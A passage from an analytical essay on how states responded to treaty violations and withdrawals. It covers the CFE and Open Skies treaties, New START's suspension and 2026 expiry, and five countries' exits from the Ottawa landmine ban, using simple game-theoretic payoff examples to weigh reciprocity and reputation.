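Evidence that leaving the treaty harmed the United States is harder to find. It left lawfully, after a breach that its allies accepted as real, and they kept asking for its missiles. Russian officials often cite the American exit, along with the earlier one from the treaty limiting missile defences, as evidence of bad faith. But when they refuse talks, the reasons they give are mostly about weapons. In November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents promised in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026) reports that Ryabkov said afterwards there were no grounds for formal talks, either with the United States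 alone or with China as well. He argued that it would be rash to consider nuclear weapons alone when new kinds of weapon were appearing.

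## The CFE and Open Skies treaties

In practice, the INF Treaty had only two sides, so the United States could respond to Russia's breach by withdrawing. In a treaty with 30 members, a government that stops complying because one member has cheated may also let down 28 others that kept their word. Two European agreements show how governments dealt with this problem. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in 1990, limits tanks and other heavy weapons. The Treaty on Open Skies, signed in 1992, lets its members photograph one another's territory from the air. Russia stopped complying with the CFE Treaty in 2007 and left it in 2023. The United States left Open Skies in 2020, and Russia followed a year later.

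### Limits from the Atlantic to the Urals

The Soviet Union ended the Cold War with far more tanks and guns in Europe than NATO had, and Western governments feared a surprise attack. The *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)* (1990) set equal ceilings on the weapons NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact could hold between the Atlantic and the Urals. Each alliance could have 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters, and divided these totals among its members. The treaty also limited any single country to about a third of all the weapons allowed in the area, such as 13,300 tanks. No member could station forces in another member's territory without that member's agreement.

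Members of the CFE treaty told each other every year what weapons they had and where, and inspectors checked. By 2008 they had eliminated more than 52,000 weapons and carried out some 6,000 inspections, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty and the Adapted CFE*. The German Federal Foreign Office gives a higher figure, about 60,000 heavy weapons destroyed by the mid-1990s. Many states chose to go well below their limits.

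### Russian troops in Georgia and Moldova

The Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, and several of its members later joined NATO, so ceilings for two opposing alliances no longer made sense. In November 1999 the CFE members signed an adapted treaty in Istanbul. It set separate limits on each country's own weapons and on all ground weapons in its territory, including foreign ones. It would take effect only when all 30 members had ratified it.

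Russia made separate promises in Istanbul about its troops in Georgia and Moldova. The OSCE's *Final Act of the Conference of the States Parties to the Treaty* (1999) includes a joint statement in which Russia agreed to close two of its bases in Georgia by July 2001 and to negotiate with Georgia over two more. Russia also agreed to cut its weapons there by the end of 2000 to 153 tanks, 241 armoured vehicles and 140 artillery pieces, the most the adapted treaty would allow as a temporary deployment. It promised to remove its treaty-limited weapons from Moldova by the end of 2001 and, according to the summit declaration published by the OSCE (1999), all its forces by the end of 2002.

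These promises were political, not legally binding, but NATO members refused to ratify the adapted treaty until Russia kept them. Russia removed its declared heavy weapons from Moldova on time, and by late 2007 it had handed over the two Georgian bases left for negotiation. But Russian soldiers stayed in Moldova, and Georgia disputed whether Russia had left the base at Gudauta, in the breakaway region of Abkhazia.

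NATO had a reasonable case, because the original treaty already required a host's consent. But the refusal meant that Russia got nothing for keeping part of its promise, and the argument about troops in two small countries blocked a revision that both Russia and NATO wanted. Russia also had a grievance because Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia joined NATO in 2004 without any limits on their weapons. They could not join the original treaty, which had no provision for new members, or the adapted one until it took effect.

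### Russia's suspension of 2007

In July 2007 Russia gave notice that it would suspend the CFE treaty, and on 12 December it stopped sending data and accepting inspections. It said it would no longer observe the treaty's limits but had no plans to build up its forces.

The CFE treaty provided for withdrawal but not for suspension. In a note recorded in the Dutch government's Treaty Database under *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, Russia argued that the right to leave a treaty must include the smaller right to suspend it. Britain, Turkey and others reserved the right to treat the suspension as a material breach. Russia's argument is partly sensible, since a suspension is easier to reverse than a withdrawal. But a state that withdraws gives up its rights as a member, while Russia kept its seat on the treaty's commission in Vienna and the other members kept sending it their data.

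### Why the answer took four years

The delay arose because NATO members chose to keep complying while they tried to bring Russia back to the treaty. Detection was not the problem, since Russia had announced what it was doing. In December 2007 NATO (2007) called the treaty a cornerstone of security in Europe and offered Russia a package of parallel steps, in which its members would move towards ratifying the adapted treaty as Russia dealt with its remaining troops. This corrected the weakness in NATO's earlier position, but Russia did not accept the offer.

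Russia then fought a war with Georgia in August 2008. Afterwards it recognised two Georgian regions, Abkhazia and South Ossetia, as independent states and kept troops in both. This made the dispute about consent much harder to settle. Russia considered the two regions the hosts and said they had agreed to the troops, but nearly every other state considered Georgia the host, and Georgia had not agreed.

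President Barack Obama's administration tried again in 2010. American and Russian officials met seven times between June and December, and all 30 members met six times with the six NATO allies outside the treaty. Collina reports in *CFE Treaty Talks Stall* that the talks stopped in May 2011 because Russia would not accept the principle of host consent or resume compliance with the old treaty during negotiations. Officials told him that agreement would have required new instructions from senior Russian leaders, for whom the subject was not a high priority.

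The delay also caused NATO little military harm. In January 2007, according to the Arms Control Association, the NATO members in the treaty declared 61,281 treaty-limited weapons, about 60% of their allowance, and Russia declared 23,266, about 82% of its allowance. The U.S. Department of State's *Compliance with the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2011) concluded that none of the violations it found was militarily significant to the United States or to NATO as a whole. The United States was also trying to improve relations with Russia, and signed New START with it in April 2010 while Russia was refusing every CFE inspection.

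By November 2010 Russia had refused 90 requests to inspect its forces. The same State Department report argued on reputational grounds against letting this pass, since governments might conclude that they could disregard their obligations at will if nobody challenged violations.

### An answer aimed at Russia alone

On 22 November 2011 the United States stopped giving Russia its annual data and notifications under the CFE treaty and stopped accepting Russian inspections. The Dutch government's Treaty Database lists 15 other NATO members that lodged notices about such a step, and Moldova did the same in December. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Suspends CFE Treaty Implementation* reports that the United States promised to keep to its weapons limits, to keep meeting all its obligations to the treaty's other members, and to resume full compliance if Russia did.

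NATO members' response matched Russia's actions fairly closely, except on the limits. A government can withhold its data from Russia while sending it to France, or turn away Russian inspectors while admitting Ukrainian ones, but it cannot exceed its tank limit toward Russia alone. If NATO members had exceeded their limits in response to Russia, they would have broken their promises to everyone else as well. They also did not want to build the extra tanks.

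The United States and its allies had good reason to keep the rest of the treaty, because it still let them inspect countries that mattered to them. In the first eleven months of 2010, they carried out about 40 CFE inspections in Ukraine, Belarus, Armenia and Azerbaijan. Armenia and Azerbaijan were in conflict over Nagorno-Karabakh, and the treaty's annual data gave outsiders some warning of how each was arming.

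Azerbaijan was breaking the CFE treaty. It had over 300 more tanks and artillery pieces than its limits allowed, and said it could not meet some obligations while part of its territory was under occupation. NATO members complained but kept carrying out the treaty with Azerbaijan. It reported its excess weapons in its annual data and still admitted inspectors, so its partial compliance was worth keeping, whereas NATO members had much less compliance to lose from Russia.

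### Why the answer had little effect on Russia

Victoria Nuland, the State Department's spokeswoman, hoped these countermeasures would help bring Russia back to negotiations, according to The Washington Times (2011). The Russian Foreign Ministry, however, called the motives understandable and said there was "nothing dramatic" in the decision (*Russian MFA Press and Information Department Comment on the Decision*, 2011). Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, said in Washington that it had "absolutely no meaning for us" (Arms Control Today, *U.S.-Russia Missile Defense Talks Deadlock*).

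The claim is believable, even though a government has reason to play down a punishment. Russia could still get information on NATO forces through Open Skies flights and the Vienna Document, a separate European agreement on exchanging military data. Fox News' *U.S. to Stop Sharing Data With Russia on U.S. Forces in Europe* described the American step as mostly symbolic because Belarus, a Russian ally, still received the same data and could pass it on. To keep the data from Russia, NATO members would have had to withhold it from Belarus, which was still admitting their inspectors.

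In the missile game, the threat of punishment works because punishment cuts the cheating state's payoff from 5 to 1. If the response cut the payoff only to 4, the state would still do better than the 3 it gets by complying, so it would not return to compliance however much it valued the future. NATO's response probably came too late to deter Russia, and a faster response of the same kind would hardly have worked better.

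### How the CFE Treaty came apart in 2023

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was the kind of war the CFE treaty was meant to prevent, but most members kept applying the treaty among themselves. Poland stopped applying it to Belarus, which had helped Russia invade. In October 2023 Belarus suspended it with Poland and the Czech Republic, but promised to keep its obligations to all other members. Reciprocity could still work between pairs of members without ending the whole treaty.

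Russia gave notice of withdrawal from the CFE treaty on 9 June 2023 and left on 7 November. It cited NATO's growth, its members' failure to ratify the adapted treaty, and the recent accession of Finland, which it called the last straw. On the day Russia left, NATO announced that its members in the treaty intended to suspend it, calling it unsustainable to comply while Russia did not. The American suspension took effect on 7 December and applied to every other member (Sullivan 2023, *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on United States Suspension*).

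In its note to the Dutch government, the depositary, Germany described the change in terms close to those of reciprocity theory. It argued that without Russia, its own duties had become "to a large extent unilateral obligations" and had lost their most substantial reward.

An example with invented numbers shows why a NATO member might stay in the treaty in 2007 and suspend it in 2023. Suppose Russia's compliance is worth 5 a year to the member, all the other members' compliance together is worth 2, and the burden of its own compliance is 1. When everyone complies, the member gains 6. When Russia stops, the member still gains 1, so it stays. If war in Europe raises the burden to 3, because the member wants to move tanks east without reporting them, staying leaves it worse off by 1. But if Russia returned to compliance, the member would gain 4 even with the higher burden. It therefore has reason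 to suspend the treaty but keep the option of resuming it, as most of the governments said in their notes that they were doing.

The timing fits this explanation less well. The war had made compliance more burdensome 21 months before NATO members acted, and Russia's formal departure changed little in practice, since it had ignored the treaty for almost 16 years. The most likely reason NATO members waited is that none wanted to be blamed for ending the treaty. Russia's exit also ended any hope that it would resume compliance.

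NATO members had rejected Russia's suspension of the CFE Treaty in 2007, so they needed a different legal ground for their own. Most relied on a fundamental change of circumstances, which the Vienna Convention recognises in narrow conditions. The war in Ukraine supports that argument better than Russia's withdrawal does, because the negotiators who wrote the exit clause presumably foresaw that a state might use it. The United States also accepted in its note that Russia had a right to leave.

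Other members slowly joined the first group in suspending the treaty. Moldova and Belarus gave general notices in June 2024, and Kazakhstan followed in December 2025. By then the depositary had recorded suspensions by 26 of the 29 remaining members, all except Armenia, Azerbaijan and Ukraine. No arms race broke out immediately when the limits lapsed. Germany said it would keep to its national limits anyway, according to PBS's *NATO freezes Cold War-era treaty after Russia withdraws*. The war has driven European rearmament since then far more than the end of the treaty has.

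### How Open Skies flights worked

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. Moscow refused because it expected the flights to be used for spying, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance*. President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989. The resulting treaty took effect in 2002 and eventually had 34 members.

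Each member of the Open Skies treaty had to accept a set number of flights a year over any part of its territory. A country planning a flight gave at least 72 hours' notice of its arrival, then agreed a route with its host. The aircraft carried no weapons, and its cameras could show objects about 30 centimetres across. People from both countries flew together, so the host knew what the visitors were photographing. Any other member could buy copies of the pictures.

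American spy satellites could see more than the cameras on Open Skies flights, but most European members had no such satellites, as researchers quoted by The Moscow Times (2021) pointed out. The treaty gave them pictures they could check for themselves and discuss openly. A small country could also use images from flights it had not paid for.

### Limits answered with limits

In 2014 Russia limited these flights to 500 kilometres over Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania. It said that a long Polish flight criss-crossing the region had disrupted civil aviation. The limit made it hard to photograph all of this small but heavily armed region in one flight. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also lists Russian restrictions on flights over Moscow and Chechnya.

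Another restriction came directly from the war in Georgia, and the disagreement that had blocked the adapted CFE Treaty now damaged Open Skies too. The Open Skies treaty kept flights at least 10 kilometres from the border of any neighbouring country that was not a member. Russia applied this rule along its borders with Abkhazia and South Ossetia, which it had recognised as independent. By accepting the restriction, other members would have seemed to agree that the two regions were no longer part of Georgia. Georgia had already refused Russian flights over its territory, and in 2018 a dispute between the two countries over the yearly allocation of flights stopped regular flights for all members.

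A refuelling airfield in Crimea, which Russia had annexed from Ukraine in 2014, caused a similar problem. The defence publisher Janes lists the airfield among the American complaints.

The United States responded from 2018 by limiting the length of Russian flights over Hawaii and withdrawing permission for overnight stops at two air bases. These restrictions affected Russia without reducing what other members could see, and Washington could easily reverse them. In February 2020 Russia allowed a flight over Kaliningrad that exceeded its own limit. The American restrictions may have helped, but by then the United States was also openly considering leaving the treaty, which was a much larger threat.

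### The American exit and Russia's demand

In May 2020 the Trump administration gave six months' notice of withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, citing Russia's violations. Davis notes in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies* that the administration had been threatening to leave since at least October 2019. European allies urged it to stay, but the United States left on 22 November 2020.

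Leaving the Open Skies Treaty was a poor way to punish Russia. Kaliningrad makes up less than a thousandth of Russia's territory, and the United States gave up its flights over the rest. Russia lost its flights over the United States but could still photograph American bases in Europe. The administration may have valued the treaty less than its allies did because it had satellites. In that case, the violations gave it a reason to leave a treaty it did not much want, as Russia's breach of the INF Treaty had.

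Russia stayed in the Open Skies Treaty at first and asked the remaining members to guarantee that they would not share their images of Russia with the United States, and that it could still fly over American bases on their territory. The treaty already restricted the images to members, but Russia wanted further assurances and did not get them. In January 2021 it announced that it would leave too. The Fulcrum reports Russia's argument that the other members could no longer guarantee to keep the data from the United States.

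Russia's complaint about unequal treatment was fair. If an ally gave Washington its pictures, the United States would retain much of the treaty's benefit while keeping Russian aircraft out. A written guarantee would have done little to prevent this, since images are easy to copy and NATO members routinely share intelligence. NATO had faced the same difficulty in 2011, when it stopped sending data to Russia but still sent it to Belarus, which could pass it on. Even so, sharing the pictures would have done Russia limited harm, because American satellites could photograph the same places in more detail.

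Russia still left the United States time to return. The Biden administration reviewed the withdrawal, but in May 2021 it said it would not rejoin. *Putin confirms Russian exit from Open Skies Treaty* (Isachenkov, 2021) reports that President Putin signed the law on Russia's exit in June. *Russia Officially Leaves Open Skies Treaty* (Rammer, 2021) quotes the Russian complaint that the American departure had "seriously upset the balance of interests" among the members. Russia's membership ended on 18 December 2021, nearly 13 months after America's.

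### The members who stayed

The Open Skies Treaty remains in force among 32 countries, though none of them can now use it to fly over Russia or the United States. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that they pledged to continue after Russia left. France and Britain had said they would remain fully committed, while Germany's arms control commissioner spoke of "significant strain", according to Arms Control Today's *Members Discuss Open Skies Treaty After Russia Withdraws*.

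Most of the countries still in the Open Skies Treaty are NATO allies with little need to inspect one another. Katarina Kertysova, a researcher at the European Leadership Network, argued in 2021 that flights over Ukraine, Georgia and Bosnia and Herzegovina were still useful. She also saw value in the treaty's provision for extra flights in a crisis, which members had used over Ukraine in 2014. Some of that value disappeared within months, when Russia's invasion closed Ukraine's airspace to ordinary flights.

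Staying in Open Skies restricts a member much less than staying in the CFE Treaty would. An Open Skies member has to admit a few unarmed aircraft but can station its tanks where it likes. CFE members that kept to the treaty after November 2023 would have had to limit their own forces while Russia faced no limits. This difference probably explains why 32 countries could keep Open Skies in force without Russia, while nearly all CFE members suspended that treaty.

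## New START and its expiry in 2026

In 2023 Russia suspended New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The United States responded by withholding data while keeping to the limits, as NATO members had done in 2011 after Russia suspended the CFE Treaty. For the next three years both governments promised to stay within the caps, but neither let the other check. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, yet by late September there was no public sign that either country had gone over the old limits.

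### The limits and the inspections

Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in April 2010, and it took effect in February 2011. It allowed each country:

- 1,550 deployed warheads
- 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers
- 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers in all, deployed or not

The limit of 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and heavy bombers made it harder for either side to keep spare launchers and load them quickly. Both countries met the treaty's limits by the February 2018 deadline, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). The five-year extension of February 2021 was the only one the treaty permitted.

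Satellites can't show how many warheads a missile carries, so each country could make 18 inspections a year. In up to ten of them, the host declared the number of warheads on every deployed missile at a base, and the inspectors chose one missile and checked its number. The two countries also exchanged full data every March and September, and notified each other when a missile or launcher moved or changed status. A joint commission met at least twice a year to deal with problems.

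### From a pandemic pause to a suspension

The United States and Russia agreed to halt inspections in 2020 because of COVID-19, according to *The End of New START*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The United States tried to restart them in 2022, but in August Russia barred American inspectors, complaining that its own inspectors did not have equal access to the United States. Russia then called off a November meeting of the treaty's commission the day before it was due to start.

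President Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending the treaty. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, he said Russia would not resume its obligations unless the United States ended its support for Ukraine and brought France and Britain into arms control talks. Russia stopped sending data and notifications a week later, but promised to keep to the numerical limits.

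Putin's demand about Ukraine makes the suspension look like a linkage penalty, since Russia was withholding cooperation on nuclear weapons to change American policy on the war. He also had a military complaint about Ukraine's strikes on Russian bomber bases, accusing the West of helping with them while asking to inspect such bases. American officials wanted to keep nuclear arms control separate from the war. Secretary of State Antony Blinken said he would discuss nuclear limits "irrespective of anything else going on in the world". Ryabkov, the Russian deputy foreign minister, rejected this approach as "compartmentalization" that singled out the issues Washington cared about.

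The treaty had no provision for suspension, but its supreme-interests clause would have let Russia withdraw on three months' notice. By suspending the treaty instead, Russia gave up inspections it was not using. It had not asked to send a team to the United States since February 2020. Suspension also avoided giving Washington a reason to drop the treaty's limits.

### Why Washington called its response a countermeasure

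The United States responded on 30 March 2023 by withholding its regular data, after confirming that Russia would not send its own. On 1 June it stopped sending notifications about its missiles and launchers, revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and withdrew clearance for their aircraft. It also said it would not share data from missile test flights, although the treaty required such sharing only when the two sides had agreed on which flights to cover.

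In international law, a countermeasure is an act that would normally break an obligation but is allowed when a state uses it to induce another state to stop its own violation. It has to be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. The US Department of State's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) argues that the American steps met these conditions. The United States had told Russia about the steps in advance and offered to undo them if Russia complied again, which it could have done quickly by sending the missing data and issuing new visas.

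Washington's legal position also helped to preserve the limits. It maintained that Russia's suspension was invalid and that the treaty therefore still bound Russia to 1,550 warheads. The United States withheld only the kinds of cooperation that Russia was withholding. Suspending the whole treaty in response to a material breach would have released both countries from the caps.

These steps did not bring Russia back into compliance. Russia had not been carrying out inspections anyway, and it had apparently decided it could do without the data it lost. In May the United States even published its own totals, though these were only a small part of the data it had withheld. As with NATO's response in 2011, the punishment was too mild to outweigh the benefits of a violation.

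The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, doubts that the United States can or will respond promptly to violations. It argues that the country would be better off without arms control until it takes enforcement more seriously. Seven months did pass between Russia's ban on inspectors and the first American countermeasure. But the obvious stronger response was to exceed the treaty's limits, which would probably have ended Russia's restraint too.

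### Did Russia stay within the limits?

In March 2022 Russia declared 1,474 deployed warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*. In its last declaration, that September, it declared 1,549, one below the limit, so even a small increase afterward would have put it over.

The best public evidence on what happened next is the US Department of State's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025). American officials had high confidence that Russia did not engage in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits in 2024. They thought Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and may have exceeded it by a few warheads at times. They could not certify that Russia had complied, but they did not conclude that its violations threatened American security.

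This is about what one would expect satellites and other intelligence to reveal. To add hundreds of warheads, Russia would have had to open many silos and bring submarines into port, and the United States would have had a fair chance of noticing. An extra 20 warheads would be much harder to detect. Ordinary maintenance might also explain them, because a submarine's warheads count again when it returns to service. Russia could have helped settle the question, but in December 2024 it repeated its promise to keep to the limits and declined to discuss the American concerns.

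Russian officials had to rely on similar methods to judge the United States, which was further below the warhead limit. In May 2023, the United States published a count of 1,419 deployed warheads.

### Putin's offer and the end of the treaty

On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to observe the numerical limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. He did not offer to restore inspections. President Trump said in October that the offer sounded like a good idea, but in January 2026 he told The New York Times, "If it expires, it expires." The day before the treaty ended, Russia's foreign ministry said it still had not received a formal answer.

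On 5 February Trump wrote that he wanted a new and better treaty instead of an extension. His administration wanted an agreement that would also cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and China, whose much smaller arsenal was growing fast. By then, the administration also had less reason to value a Russian promise. In remarks quoted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), Secretary of State Marco Rubio pointed out that Russia had stopped implementing the treaty in 2023.

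The same day, Axios' *U.S. and Russia agree to observe New START nuclear pact after expiration* (2026) reported that the two countries were close to an informal understanding, which Trump's envoys Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner had discussed with Russian officials in Abu Dhabi. One source said that both sides would observe the treaty's terms for at least six months while they negotiated, though both presidents still had to approve the plan. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, confirmed an "understanding" that both sides would act responsibly and start talks soon. The White House press secretary said she knew of no such deal. In mid-February Christopher Yeaw, the State Department official responsible for arms control, also said he knew of none and that the decision was still the president's.

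Whatever the envoys agreed would have been hard to enforce. Lewis and Stein (2026) point out in the podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over* that limits without agreed definitions or inspections let each side decide what counts. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar, thinks Russia broke New START by stationing its Oreshnik missile in Belarus. That is true only if the Oreshnik is a long-range missile, but Russia calls it intermediate-range.

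### Conduct since February 2026

Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament on 11 February that Russia would keep to the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. He added that he had reason to believe the Americans were in no hurry to exceed them, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026). The United States made no matching promise. Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, said the country had weapons in reserve that it could deploy if the president ordered it.

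The six months that Axios had mentioned ended in early August, when Kommersant reported that the two governments were holding no talks and that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals. At the end of September there was still no sign that either government had deployed extra warheads or launchers, according to DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*. This is weaker evidence than the State Department's earlier findings, because the deployment of a few hundred extra warheads might not become public for some time.

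Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China met in Shenzhen on 19 November and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it, and they announced no arms control talks, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), a Reuters report in The Korea Times. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

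Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on the sentence about nuclear war in 1985. Five nuclear powers, including all three at Shenzhen, repeated it in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. The sentence does not limit any weapon, so a government could double its arsenal without breaking it. The declaration therefore gives states very little to enforce through reciprocity or reputation.

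### Why neither side built up

A shortage of warheads cannot explain the restraint. The table shows how many weapons each country could add to its existing missiles and bombers, according to estimates in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

| | United States | Russia | Time the United States would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 | About 400 | Long, with several years for some silos |
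| Submarine missiles | 400 to 500 | 200 to 300 | Many months |
| Bombers | Up to 800 | Hundreds | Days or weeks |

Russia had almost three years between suspending New START and the treaty's expiry, which was probably long enough to add warheads to many of its missiles. Both countries have had much less time since the expiry. Slow preparation could explain part of the restraint in 2026, particularly by the United States, whose modernisation programme is already late and short of staff.

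Cost and danger also seem to matter, judging by how the United States has handled its bombers. New START counted each bomber as one warhead however many weapons it carried, so either country could have loaded its bombers without exceeding the limit. The United States has still kept its bombers' nuclear weapons in storage since 1992. Loaded aircraft are more exposed to accidents and terrorist attacks, and a country that already has well over a thousand warheads deployed may see little use for more.

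Reputation for compliance cannot explain American restraint since February 2026, because the United States no longer has a promise to keep. It may explain some of Russia's restraint. By offering to keep the treaty's limits, Russia appeared more responsible than the United States, and China's disarmament ambassador urged Washington to respond positively. But Russia could have gained this advantage while secretly exceeding the limits, since nobody was inspecting its missiles. Russia had also accepted some damage to its reputation earlier, when it stopped inspections that the treaty required.

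Reciprocity fits Russia's statements best, since both Putin and Lavrov made Russian restraint conditional on American restraint. Reciprocity also gave the United States a reason to hold off on adding warheads. Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American negotiators, told senators in February that Russia could add warheads faster than the United States if an arms race began.

Reciprocity does not have to be very strong if the temptation to cheat is small. In the missile game, suppose a secret lead is worth 3.5 instead of 5, because a few hundred more warheads add little to an arsenal this large. Even if the other side takes three years to respond, a government should comply as long as its discount factor is at least about 0.58. If the extra warheads are not worth the expense and danger, the government would comply even if it expected no response.

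To tell these cases apart, we would need to see what one country does after the other openly exceeds the limits. If the United States deployed more warheads because of China and Russia followed within months, that would suggest reciprocity had been restraining Russia. If Russia did nothing, cost or lack of need would be the better explanation. If it tried to follow but took years, we would have underestimated the practical obstacles. A build-up that began without provocation, as soon as new missiles were ready, would also count against reciprocity. Reputation is harder to test, because we would have to know whether Russia had secretly broken the limits while publicly promising to keep them.

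American submarines could provide such a test. To comply with New START, the United States disabled four launch tubes on each of its missile submarines. Congress has provided $62 million, available from March 2026, to start reopening them. The United States declared 800 launchers and bombers in 2023, which was the treaty's limit. Unless it has retired some since, reopening even one tube would put it over that limit and release Russia from Lavrov's promise.

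The Pentagon may decide it does not need a larger long-range force. A strategy review reported in August would put less emphasis on destroying an enemy's nuclear weapons before it can fire them, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026). That aim has long been a reason to match increases in other countries' arsenals. If the United States gives it up and stays near the old limits, its restraint will result more from a change in strategy than from fear of Russia's response. The same review would give a larger role to shorter-range nuclear weapons, which New START never limited.

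## Withdrawals from the landmine ban in 2025 and 2026

Finland and four nearby countries left the landmine ban between December 2025 and February 2026. Under New START, Russia and the United States each had a reason to stay within the limits, because the other might otherwise exceed them. The five countries had almost no such reason to keep the landmine ban, because Russia, the country they feared, had never joined it and could lay mines whether they complied or not. If anything besides sympathy with the ban's aims had kept them in, it was probably concern for their reputation.

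The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person touches or comes near them. It does not cover mines meant for vehicles. Members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer the banned mines. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, which held more than 55 million mines in total. The United States, China and Russia have not joined.

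Unlike the Geneva Protocol on gas, the Ottawa Convention allows no reservations, so members must do without mines even against an enemy that uses them.

Reciprocity gave Poland, Latvia and Lithuania some reason to stay, because Belarus, which borders all three, is also a member and could respond to their exit by leaving too. But Belarus had already let Russia invade Ukraine from its territory, so its promise not to use mines gave its neighbours little protection.

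### The order of events

Before leaving the landmine ban, Lithuania left the 2008 convention that bans cluster munitions. These weapons scatter small bombs, some of which fail to explode on impact and later kill civilians, much as mines do. Lithuania's parliament voted to leave in July 2024, the government gave notice in September, and on 6 March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the convention.

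On 18 March the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention. No state had ever left it, according to *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle jalkaväkimiinojen käytön, varastoinnin, tuotannon ja siirron kieltämisestä* (2025), the Finnish Government's proposal asking parliament to approve withdrawal.

| Country | Joined | Gave notice | Left |
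|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, says more states have withdrawn from the landmine ban than from any other humanitarian disarmament treaty. Ukraine could not withdraw in the same way, and in July 2025 it declared that it had suspended the convention.

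A member that wants to leave the Ottawa treaty must give six months' notice and explain its reasons fully to the other members and the UN Security Council. Unlike a supreme-interests clause, the treaty's exit clause does not limit which reasons count. But if the state is at war when the six months end, the treaty binds it until the war is over. This rule is meant to keep the ban in force when armies most want mines. It also gives a government that fears invasion a reason to leave early, because a withdrawal begun after the invasion would not take effect during the war.

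### Why Finland joined and why it left

Concern for its reputation had helped persuade Finland to join the convention. According to the Finnish Government's proposal, Finland weighed national defence against its standing as a country that promotes arms control, humanitarian law and human rights. It joined although its armed forces did not recommend giving up mines. Finland destroyed about a million mines by 2015 and spent some €200 million on substitutes such as drones and night-vision equipment.

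A 2012 Finnish defence review described the threat of a large-scale attack as small. The 2024 review said that Finland must be able to fight a large-scale war lasting years.

This could change the decision even if Finland valued its reputation as much as before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Finland would lose standing worth 5 a year by leaving the ban, and that mines would be worth 200 in a year when Russia invaded. If the chance of invasion is 1% a year, mines are worth an average of 2 a year and Finland stays. If the chance rises to 5%, they are worth 10 and Finland leaves. The threat may also make other governments more forgiving. If their sympathy halves the loss of standing to 2.5, Finland leaves once the chance of invasion passes 1.25%, instead of 2.5%.

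Finnish politicians discussed the damage openly. In *Valiokunnan mietintö UaVM 4/2025 vp* (2025), the Finnish Parliament's Foreign Affairs Committee accepted that withdrawal would have negative consequences. It called leaving a humanitarian treaty exceptional and said the decision would make it harder to get every country to join. The committee had heard that others pressed Finland to stay before Finland announced its plans, but that allies and partners had since shown broad understanding. Suomenmaa's *Ottawan sopimuksesta irtaantuminen ei ole läpihuutojuttu* reports that Antti Kurvinen, who led the Centre Party's parliamentary group, answered the worry about reputation by pointing to Finland's long border with Russia. He added that Finland would use mines quite differently from the armies in the African civil wars that had inspired the ban.

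The committee also proposed ways to limit the damage. Finland would keep to another treaty that restricts how armies lay and mark mines, and would lay none in peacetime. It might rejoin the convention if the threat receded. It had also provisionally set aside about €15 million for clearing mines and helping victims abroad in 2026–2030, much less than the €200 million it had spent on replacing its mines.

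The other governments made similar promises in their withdrawal notices, which the United Nations circulated in 2025 as *Estonia*, *Latvia* and *Poland*. Estonia called its decision a "limited and proportionate response" and reaffirmed its commitment to humanitarian law. Latvia pointed out that it had kept the ban for 20 years. Poland left "with deep regret" but complained that enemies could exploit its "legal and moral restraint". Lithuania's foreign minister called his country's commitment to humanitarian law "unwavering", according to The Odessa Journal.

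The convention requires a withdrawing state to give its reasons, but nothing obliged these governments to add promises about protecting civilians. They evidently cared what other countries would think. But the promises added little to their obligations, since humanitarian law would bind all five anyway.

### Leaving a treaty and breaking one

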